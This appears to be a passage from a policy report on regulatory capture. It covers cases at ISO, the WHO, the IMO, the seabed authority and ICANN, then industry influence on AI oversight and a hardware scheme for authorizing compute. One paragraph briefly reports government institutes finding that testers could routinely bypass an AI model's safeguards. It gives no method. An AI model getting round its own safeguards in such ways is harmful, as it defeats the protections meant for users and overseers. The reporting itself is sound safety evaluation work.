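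The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the firm, but it told the police that it had no evidence of this. It wanted to read messages encrypted on the weak machines itself, and later did so with American consent. The committee found that no Swiss defence minister before 2019 had learned of the arrangement.

The BND left at the end of 1993, and the CIA stayed until the company broke up in 2018. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television revealed the operation in February 2020, 50 years after the purchase and 43 years after the former research head went to the police. They used an internal CIA history, which GPDel considered authentic, though it found errors in its account of Switzerland.

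Buyers who could check their equipment fared better. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020) reports that the Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto AG and relied on their own technology. Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss government, which had experts who could examine the machines and influence their design, but another Swiss manufacturer did sell the government insecure ones. The committee concluded that a government needs its own cryptographic expertise and a domestic supplier, which most of Crypto AG's customers lacked.

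Even after the 2020 disclosure, the governments that had bought the weak machines said very little, because, according to Swissinfo, any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence. Swissinfo's *Journalist refused access to files linked to Crypto scandal* reports that Switzerland's highest court has since kept some of the files closed, partly because they name the countries that received the machines. Researchers who looked for capture by counting complaints would have found almost none, before or after the disclosure.

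### Why ISO refused two ciphers

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices, and the following year ISO's cryptography experts began to consider them. The United States and Russia supported the proposal in the first consultation, while Germany and Norway objected. Two of the ciphers' designers, both NSA employees, became the project's editors, so they were answering objections to their own proposal.

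The random-number standard came up at a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015. According to experts who opposed the ciphers, an NSA delegate who had also worked on that standard called it the elephant in the room and said the agency had apologized and it was time to move on. About half of the experts who sent comments before the meeting had wanted more information about the ciphers' security, preferably the reasons for their design. Designers normally publish these reasons so that others know which attacks they considered and how much security margin they left. One of the editors replied that providing the reasons was not the designers' job.

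The Japan Times' *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency* (2017) reports that academic and industry experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The agency made concessions, withdrawing the smaller versions to leave only the strongest and publishing a paper on the design in June 2017. Critics found that the paper's section on security mostly cited other people's research. The editors refused to answer when critics asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of every attack that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others.

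National standards bodies voted on the draft three times. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

If one opponent had switched sides in the first or third ballot, the draft would have had enough votes. It had enough in the second, but ISO defines consensus much as 3GPP does, so the experts could cite sustained opposition to obtain another ballot. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it, and four abstained.

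Stopping the ciphers probably took expertise as well as distrust. Many national bodies have nobody who can judge a cipher, and they abstain or approve by default. In the first ballot 26 abstained, more than voted either for or against. The refusal depended on a few countries that sent cryptographers, often academics, who knew what was missing from the NSA's paper and kept asking for it for three years. ISO's members also gave up little by refusing because, as Tech Monitor notes, ISO already recognized two ciphers for small devices, one from Orange and one from Sony.

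The refusal does not show that the ciphers were unsafe. The experts' statement said it was not a judgement on their quality, and Neal Ziring, an NSA technical director, replied that years of analysis inside and outside the agency had found them sound. Nobody has publicly broken the full versions. The opponents may therefore have kept out two good ciphers, which would be one consequence for the NSA of the earlier standard. Most accounts of the meetings also come from those opponents, so they give only one side of the editors' conduct, although nobody disputes the votes.

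In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote against Simon and Speck, ISO published standards that use both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different ISO committee, which handles barcodes and similar technology, was responsible for these standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one for Simon in April 2024. An applicant that loses in one committee can therefore try another where fewer people are equipped to object.

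The demand that designers explain their choices applies to other states too. In 2019 the French researcher Léo Perrin found an undisclosed pattern in a component of two Russian algorithms, which the designers said they had generated at random. ISO had already adopted one of the two. Nobody has shown that the pattern weakens them, but the designers' explanation was wrong, and ISO's members learned this only because an outsider checked.

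### What reviewers ask for now

The 2014 review advised NIST to run open competitions where it could, hire more cryptographers and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST has since held an open competition to choose a cipher for small devices, the purpose for which the NSA designed Simon and Speck. It called for proposals in 2018, asked each team to publish its design and reasoning, and received 57 entries. Researchers around the world spent four years trying to break them before NIST chose Ascon, from a team with roots at Graz University of Technology in Austria. NIST published the final standard in August 2025.

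NIST also explains its choices more fully. In March 2025 it selected HQC, an encryption method meant to resist future quantum computers, and published a report comparing it with the rivals it had rejected. It planned to release a draft standard for comment in 2026 and a final version in 2027. One of the original rivals, SIKE, had been open to public analysis for nearly five years when two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022. Open review found the flaw before SIKE became a standard, but a few years without a successful attack do not prove a method safe.

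Some governments no longer want to depend on American reviewers. South Korea chose four quantum-resistant algorithms from its own competition in January 2025, and a Chinese institute invited proposals from around the world the following month. Separate competitions duplicate work and may make equipment less compatible, but they also train more people to judge proposals. ISO had too few such people when it voted on Simon and Speck.

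Open procedures have not ended suspicion of the NSA. In 2025 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein complained that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had adopted a draft without real consensus. The draft would let internet connections use a new quantum-resistant method alone, as the NSA prefers for American national security systems. Bernstein wants an older method used alongside it in case the new one fails. The responsible official ruled that the group had consensus. Both sides were arguing over a published method and a public record of who had supported it, which critics of the random-number standard did not have in 2005.

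A government can study a published cipher for years and still be unable to tell whether the equipment it buys implements the cipher faithfully. It would have the same problem with the trusted chip in a compute authorization scheme.

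## Bodies that resisted or reversed industry influence

ISO's members kept out two NSA ciphers. A few other international bodies have turned down a powerful applicant or undone its influence after discovering it. Those cases involved cigarette makers, oil refiners, shipowners, a seabed mining company and a private equity firm.

### The WHO and the tobacco companies

Cigarette makers wanted the WHO to leave tobacco alone because its campaigns encouraged governments to tax cigarettes and restrict smoking. Lawsuits in the United States later forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 1999 the WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, asked a committee of outside experts to read them. The committee's report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), is probably the most detailed account of an industry's campaign against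 an international body.

In November 1988 senior Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, and listed 26 threats to their business, with the WHO's tobacco programme first. Tobacco companies tried to cut the WHO's tobacco budget and set other UN agencies against it. They saw the FAO, which had long supported tobacco growing, as a "natural ally". They also funded the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which claimed to represent farmers, and argued to delegates from developing countries that smoking was a rich-country problem.

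The tobacco companies also had people inside the WHO, including a temporary adviser to a committee on pesticide safety whom they secretly paid. Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, joined a committee of the WHO's regional office for the Americas in 1990, and the papers indicate that he billed British American Tobacco a monthly fee for part of his time there. In one of its papers, the company credited him with persuading the office to drop tobacco from its priorities for a year. Dietrich denied that the industry had paid him for this work, and an official at the office denied that he had any influence over its tobacco policy.

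The companies' own documents leave no serious doubt about their intentions. Their success is harder to judge, since consultants tend to exaggerate their achievements to clients. The experts found that some tactics had worked and others had not, and in some cases they could not tell. A Philip Morris vice-president told Swissinfo, in *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*, that the papers did not show obstruction, but conceded that the company had probably been too aggressive in the past.

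After the tobacco industry's secret influence had been exposed, governments wrote a rule against it. The WHO's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, took effect in 2005. Its Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In November 2008 the treaty's members adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which start from the premise that the industry's interests and those of public health cannot be reconciled. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They should refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and draft laws from the industry. Governments should also keep tobacco company employees, including those of state-owned companies, off advisory committees and delegations to the treaty's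 conferences. On paper, this closes the gap that Codex leaves open by letting governments bring company staff as advisers.

The guidelines only encourage governments to act, and most have done little. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations and found that governments had carried out 16% of them, or about four per country. Most of those four came from general conflict-of-interest rules that were unrelated to the treaty. The study probably understates what governments do, because it relied on poor official reports and missed unwritten practices. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone*, note that 73% of members reported taking "some measures", but this could mean a single step. They found that officials in other ministries often see the rule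 as the health ministry's job, and that it conflicts with their habit of consulting business.

Recent evidence points to decline. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) compared 90 countries with their previous scores and found that 46 had worsened and 34 had improved. Campaign groups do the scoring, so the index may reflect how closely each group watches its government, but some of the incidents are hard to dispute. Malaysia's deputy health minister admitted in parliament that lobbying had led the government to drop a plan to ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards. New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd in two years, which Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* attributes largely to the repeal of a similar law and to tax cuts that benefited Philip Morris. In India, 19 states had adopted Article 5.3 policies by 2023,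 but *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) still describes implementation as "far from desired".

The treaty's own meetings have also faced industry interference. *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) describes the November 2025 conference as stalled by disputes between countries and by industry interference. After the conference, a senior official of the health organization Vital Strategies complained about who was sitting on national delegations. Tobacco Reporter's *HPW Says 'Industry Interference' Stalled COP Decisions* reports that complaint and the industry's complaint that the meetings are secretive and exclude it.

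Excluding an industry is also easier when the regulator does not need its help. *What can tobacco control teach us about vested interests in food* (Zhou, Jones et al., 2025) contrasts tobacco with infant formula, where manufacturers took part as "equal participants" in a 1979 meeting that led to the WHO's marketing code. The paper credits the exclusion of tobacco companies with helping to cut smoking from about one adult in three in 2000 to one in five in 2022, but accepts that food regulators sometimes need companies' technical help, for example on safety. A body authorizing AI compute would need chip makers' help even more, so it could not adopt Article 5.3 in full.

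### Cleaner ship fuel at the IMO

Pollution from burning sulphur in ship fuel damages people's lungs and hearts. In 2008 the IMO's members agreed to lower the global limit on sulphur to 0.50% in 2020. According to Ship Technology, they would postpone the change to 2025 if a review found that refineries could not supply enough cleaner fuel. The new fuel would cost more, so shipowners had a reason to prefer the later date, as did refiners that would have to buy new equipment.

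The IMO gave the review to a group led by CE Delft, a Dutch consultancy, which found that there would be enough fuel. EnSys, an American firm that had bid for the work and lost, produced a rival study with another consultancy, Navigistics. Maritime Professional's *Breaking Down IMO's 0.5% Bunker Sulfur Cap* reports that BIMCO, a large association of shipping companies, and an oil and gas industry association supported the rival study. That study, which was submitted to the IMO, predicted that refiners would have "extreme difficulty" meeting demand, according to Bunker Index (2016).

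The rival study had some basis. CE Delft's official forecast assumed that refineries had enough equipment to remove the sulphur, and acknowledged that they would have to expand it if they did not. CE Delft also had to guess how many ships would fit scrubbers, which clean the exhaust and allow a ship to keep burning dirty fuel. According to DieselNet, it forecast that 3,800 ships would have them by 2020 and would burn around 36 million tonnes of heavy fuel, out of a total demand of 320 million. IBIA, the trade body for marine fuel suppliers, said in *Global cap in 2020* that the official forecast might be too optimistic.

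In October 2016 IMO members kept 2020 as the start date for the 0.50% limit. Center on Global Energy Policy's *IMO Roundtable* records that many analysts had expected a delay, and that the International Energy Agency had assumed 2025 in its main forecast. Several things worked against a delay. The 2008 agreement put the burden of justifying one on those who wanted to wait, and the official study gave governments a finding to rely on. The EU had already passed a law applying the limit in its own waters from 2020, whatever the IMO decided. Finland had submitted research estimating that a five-year delay would cause about 570,000 additional early deaths. The industry was also divided, or at least not determined to fight. The International Chamber of Shipping welcomed a clear decision, as Bunker Index reports, and BIMCO said it respected the outcome.

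The limit took effect on 1 January 2020 and has stayed in force. Fuel prices jumped at the changeover and then fell. In a world fleet of some 60,000, ships reported only 55 cases in 2020 of being unable to find compliant fuel. The pandemic cut demand for fuel from that spring, so the year was not a fair test of the two forecasts, but the predicted shortage had not appeared before then.

### A new leader for the seabed authority

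The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm formerly called DeepGreen, wanted to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor, and wanted the ISA to finish the rules under which it could apply for permission. A company needs a government to sponsor it, and small island states, including Nauru, backed this one. In 2021 Nauru invoked a treaty clause that gave the ISA two years to complete the rules, after which it would have to consider an application even without them.

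Critics thought the ISA's secretariat was too close to the company. Its secretary-general, Michael Lodge, appeared in one of the company's promotional videos in 2018. The New York Times reported in 2022 that ISA staff had given the company's executives data on valuable areas that the treaty reserves for developing countries. In 2023 a German minister accused Lodge of taking sides in the members' debates. Lodge rejected the accusations, and the ISA said it had followed its rules.

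The two years ended in July 2023 without any rules, because governments could not agree on them. By then marine scientists and environmental groups were warning of lasting damage, and a growing number of governments wanted a pause on mining. On 2 August 2024 the members voted 79 to 34 to replace Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who had promised more openness. The vote is weaker evidence of resistance to industry influence than it looks, because Lodge was seeking a third term and some governments may simply have thought two were enough. No court or independent inquiry tested the claims against him, so nobody has established how much influence the company had.

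Changing the leader also did not change the treaty, under which the secretary-general does not grant mining contracts. A technical commission examines each application, and if it recommends approval, the ISA's council must approve the contract unless two-thirds of those voting object, including a majority in each of the council's groups of states. States that want to refuse a contract must therefore gather the votes to block it, the reverse of the arrangement that helped the IMO keep its date.

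The company then sought permission from the United States, which had never joined the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. Carvalho objected that no state could on its own authorize mining of the international seabed, and in July the council asked its commission to examine whether companies holding ISA contracts had broken their obligations. The ISA ended 2025 with no mining rules, and about forty governments supported a pause. The members had resisted pressure inside the ISA, but they could not stop a company from seeking a permit from a powerful state outside it.

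### The sale of .org

ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the internet's system of names and contracts with the organizations that run endings such as .com. A non-profit set up by the Internet Society ran .org, which charities and campaign groups use. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell that non-profit to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Ethos would have gained control of over ten million addresses whose owners could not easily switch to other addresses.

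Months before the sale of .org became public, ICANN had removed the contract clause that limited annual price rises for .org to 10%, although most of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. ICANN's former chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, was advising the buyer, Ethos. Critics found the sequence suspicious, but nobody has shown that Ethos had any part in removing the limit. After the sale became public, Ethos offered to restrict price rises for eight years and to set up a council to protect users.

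Charities campaigned against the sale, and members of the US Congress asked questions about it. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises non-profit corporations in the state, urged ICANN to refuse. Two weeks later its board refused under a contract clause that required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The board objected to replacing a non-profit with a firm that had to reward its investors, and to the $360 million of debt the deal would have placed on the registry. ICANN might have refused without the attorney general's letter, but the letter made approval much riskier.

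ICANN's refusal has lasted, but it did not restore the price limit that .org users had lost before the proposed sale. The contract without that limit runs until 2029, though an independent panel found in 2022 that ICANN had broken its own bylaws in the way it removed the limit. The Internet Society had wanted the sale because the proceeds would give it a steady income, and Ethos complained that ICANN was exceeding its technical role. If ICANN can weigh the public interest in a sale, other parties will lobby it over what that interest is.

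### Independent staff

Lall, whose earlier work explained the banks' success at Basel, argues in *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) that member governments are the main threat to international bodies' performance. Governments share an interest in creating an effective body, but once it is running, each is tempted to use it for its own ends. He argues that bodies perform well when their staff can set priorities and design programmes without this interference.

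Lall argues that this freedom comes from two features of the work rather than from written guarantees, which governments can ignore. First, staff who build partnerships with many outside organizations, such as charities, companies and other international bodies, gain allies who will defend them and supply money and information. Second, some work is hard for governments to monitor, such as delivering emergency food in dozens of places at once, so they cannot easily interfere with it.

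Lall tested the theory on more than fifty organizations, using performance reviews published by donor governments. Independence in practice was associated with better performance, but independence in the written rules was not. Among the food agencies he compared, the World Food Programme, which works through a large network of charities, did well, while the FAO, where governments interfered more, did badly. Tobacco companies also saw the FAO as a natural ally.

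One objection is that good performance may cause independence, since governments leave a successful agency alone and partners want to join it. Lall's statistical methods allow for effects in both directions, but they depend on debatable assumptions. Donors also judge agencies by their own priorities, and they mostly review agencies that spend aid, few of which license companies or write rules for them.

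The larger difficulty for a regulator is that Lall means independence from governments. A partnership that protects staff from ministers can give firms access to them, and work that governments cannot monitor is also hard for the public to monitor. The companies that paid WHO advisers exploited such access, and the complaint against the ISA was that its staff had grown independent of members but close to a contractor. In Lall's account of Basel, large banks gained from regulators' distance from voters. A regulator's staff therefore need protection from firms as well as from states.

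The WHO inquiry still offers the theory some support. Brundtland ordered it in response to an internal report, while several governments were defending tobacco growers. A director-general more dependent on those governments might not have had the papers examined.

### Conditions that recur

| Case | Private dealings exposed | Rival expertise | Organized opponents | Rule that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
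| WHO and tobacco | Yes, through American lawsuits | Public health researchers | Health groups and some governments | Article 5.3, written afterwards |
| IMO and ship fuel | No; both studies were before the members | CE Delft, and the research Finland submitted | The EU and environmental groups | The 2020 date stood unless fuel was short |
| ISA and seabed mining | Partly, through the press | Marine scientists | Governments wanting a pause, and environmental groups | None; the treaty favours approval |
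| ICANN and .org | Partly, after the announcement | Little | Charities, members of Congress and a state official | ICANN's consent to a change of control |

All four cases had organized opponents, who in each case included someone with power over the body or a vote in it. Charities alone had failed to save the .org price limit. Rival expertise mattered most at the IMO, where the dispute was technical, and it also mattered in ISO's vote on the ciphers and in the Montreal Protocol's panels. It was less necessary at ICANN, because judging whether a heavily indebted owner would raise prices takes no special knowledge. Only the tobacco treaty has a rule excluding the industry, and governments apply it poorly. Rules that decide what happens when members disagree seem to have been more effective. At the IMO in 2016, a deadlock would have left the early date in place, whereas a deadlock at the ISA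 can leave a company with its contract.

These conditions may matter less than they appear to, because the four cases were chosen for their outcomes. Some of the same conditions were present in disputes that ended differently. Health groups organized against formula makers at Codex and still lost the explicit reference to cross-promotion. The EU also backed the IMO's carbon charge, but there the supporters had to get the rule adopted, and the United States was threatening them. A proper test would cover every decision in which an industry wanted something, including those it won.

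Even that test would miss influence that nobody discovered. The WHO learned how far tobacco companies had gone to influence it only because American courts forced the companies to hand over their files in lawsuits about other matters.

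## Industry influence on AI oversight so far

Researchers studying AI companies' lobbying have had to rely on interviews, membership counts, news reports and the papers that companies submit to governments, because no lawsuit has opened the companies' files as widely as American lawsuits opened those of the tobacco companies. Much AI oversight is also new or voluntary, so there are few decisions to examine. Evidence from AI oversight is still the most relevant to a body that would authorize AI compute, because many of the same companies would lobby it.

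### What the studies have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed each interviewee a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most. These six came up most often:

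| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, meet them privately and invite them to events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and equip the researchers on whom officials rely | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information about their models | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
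| Media capture | Shape press coverage of AI | 7 |

A common form of agenda-setting was the argument that regulation would help China win an AI race. Most interviewees feared industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy.

The numbers count the interviews that raised each channel and don't measure its effect on policy. The sample was small and came partly from referrals, and the list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues also left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the study has no accounts from the people who do the lobbying. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, though 15 interviews included preventing harm. Without an agreed goal, they had no shared benchmark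 for judging capture.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. They call the situation an emergency but state that the study does not measure how far capture has gone. The counts depend on what journalists chose to cover. Evading a law, for example by infringing copyright, is also not capture unless the company's own efforts are the reason regulators let it off.

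Public comments on draft American rules provide a narrower test, because a company could use them to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through comments alone. But they counted only cited sources. Unpublished test results, which a company can present at a private meeting, may matter more to an official than any citation.

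### The European standards committee

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring, but leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21.

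The committee does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they were members or whom others described as members (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

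The Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in this method, but consultants and company staff probably have more to gain than others from advertising such work. The list was also incomplete. The Commission counted more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300. If there were 300, and everyone the Observatory missed came from outside industry, firms and consultancies would make up only 26%. A share that low is very unlikely, because the Commission can see the full list and accepts that industry has a majority.

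The committee's secretariat did not answer the Observatory's request for a list. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups. The European Commission gave the fullest reply in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It called the industry majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and argued that more civil society experts were taking part than for other product safety laws. It also pointed out that it can refuse to endorse a finished standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country, including those outside the committee, can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

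National standards organizations cast the votes, and a multinational can join several of them. One expert told the Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points and turned out to share a line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although they had to present the position that each country's members had agreed on. A cap on each company's votes, like 3GPP's, would not solve this problem because the votes belong to countries.

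The best evidence about influence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told the Observatory that large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it. The standard covers risks to the organization, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, so JTC 21 decided to work through the standard line by line and depart from it where the law required. The companies did not get the text they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that delay was the aim.

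The delay contributed to the EU's later decision to postpone the law's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates were December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement was part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that campaigners attribute the package to lobbying. The Commission also had a practical reason to wait, since without the standards companies would have had duties but no agreed ways to meet them.

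### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, the AI Act relies on a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, who began drafting in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts.

Meta called the second draft of the EU's AI code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission. The Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, claimed that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the two groups also planned to complain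 to the EU's ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. In Lall's account of Basel, by contrast, banks gained most by arriving first. Late access may be valuable when a voluntary code depends on companies signing it, because a company can threaten not to.

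The Commission approved the code in August 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies did not simply write the code to suit themselves, although Meta may have wanted even lighter rules. The campaigners have a stronger case on human rights. According to Birhane and colleagues, successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional, even though protecting fundamental rights is one of the AI Act's stated purposes.

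### Government testing institutes

The British and American governments each announced an institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. Neither institute could compel a company to provide a model. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research and safety feedback to the companies. The British institute has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that this was voluntary too.

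Both institutes have recruited from the companies they test, since few other people know how to test such models. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had worked at OpenAI. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. These career moves make cognitive capture possible, but nobody has shown that they led either institute to soften a finding.

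The institutes have published at least one result that a company would not have welcomed. In November 2024 they reported that testers could routinely bypass the built-in safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institutes had tested jointly. Anthropic promotes itself as a company that takes safety seriously, yet it kept giving the institutes models to test. The criticism was fairly mild, though, since the institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems. They also published four weeks after the model's release, too late to delay it. In an earlier round of tests, the British institute reported that every model it examined was highly vulnerable to basic attacks, but did not name the models.

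### Measures that companies backed in 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under one, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take on work where a financial interest could impair their judgement. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the client company in the previous 12 months. The other law creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations.

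Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. An audit may give a company some protection, because courts can consider it in lawsuits over harm from a model. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that separate California rules would add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI may want real scrutiny, or legal protection at a modest price.

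The Californian approach resembles one that *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes as a defence against capture. The paper warns that both AI companies and professions threatened by AI would try to influence a central regulator. It recommends that government license private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers receive protection from some lawsuits. But certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. California's rules on conflicts of interest reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the company still chooses its auditor.

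On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees oversee the work. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord is not a law and does not name a common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to set the standards themselves. Nvidia, which designs chips, has also lobbied against limits on chip exports.

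The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed with officials in December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai criticized the auditing clause, but she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may audit.

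Some companies have also offered to let outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to doing so in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Days later Newsom ordered a study of whether to place verification organizations inside the leading AI companies and whether to develop a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

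An evaluator inside a company can see training records and internal tests that an outsider never receives. But closeness can also lead to deference. In 2009, colleagues criticized bank supervisors at the New York Federal Reserve, including teams stationed inside the largest banks, for deferring to the banks. An evaluator who depends on the company for an office, access and perhaps a salary could easily become deferential too.

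### Telling capture from cooperation

Industry influence on AI oversight can reasonably be seen as useful cooperation. AI companies hold most of the knowledge that regulators need, and some have let institutes test their models when the institutes had no power to require it. Business also does not always get its way. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Governor Newsom signed a law limiting automated decisions about workers over the objections of the state's chamber of commerce, although that group represents employers generally, not AI developers specifically.

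The case that companies have captured AI oversight is that they have kept control at the points where an assessment could hurt them. They can withhold a model from a testing institute, skip a Californian audit and choose their own auditor under the accord. Voluntary promises may also persuade legislators that binding rules are unnecessary. Trump called the accord "self-policing" while rejecting calls for stronger regulation.

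Companies' support for a measure is consistent with both capture and cooperation, so what happens after an unfavorable assessment would be better evidence. An institute losing access after publishing an unwelcome result, or a company replacing a critical auditor with a milder one, would support the capture explanation. If auditors published serious criticisms, kept their clients and saw the faults corrected, cooperation would be the better explanation. Researchers can observe these outcomes only if companies disclose who audits them, what the auditors find and why any auditor leaves.

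Researchers could already test for industry influence on the EU code. Its drafts are public, so they could match each change to the requests of companies and civil society groups, as Haselmann and colleagues did with regulators' and banks' positions on Basel. Some changes may have removed paperwork that protected nobody. Others, such as making protections for human rights optional, moved the code away from the AI Act's stated purpose, and it would be most useful to know whether companies requested these.

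## What a body authorizing AI compute would decide, and how it could be captured

An auditor who found something alarming at a company that signed the White House accord could report it but could not switch off the company's chips, and no international body can do so either. Two published proposals would build that power into the hardware, but they differ on who should hold it.

### Three signatures a week

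In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a hardware scheme for authorizing compute. It was meant to allow the world's available compute to be cut by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI systems came close to causing a catastrophe. Buterin would rely first on legal liability for the harm that AI does, and he offered the scheme in case liability proved too weak.

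Manufacturers would fit a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Three major international bodies would each hold a secret key that produces digital signatures nobody else can forge. Every week they would sign permission for the hardware to keep running. The chip would check the signatures and stop the hardware if any were missing. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties.

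The signed permission would not name any device, so one set of signatures would work for every chip, and anyone who received it could pass it on. Buterin adds that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter. The key holders then could not send permission privately to a favoured user and would have to authorize all the chips or none.

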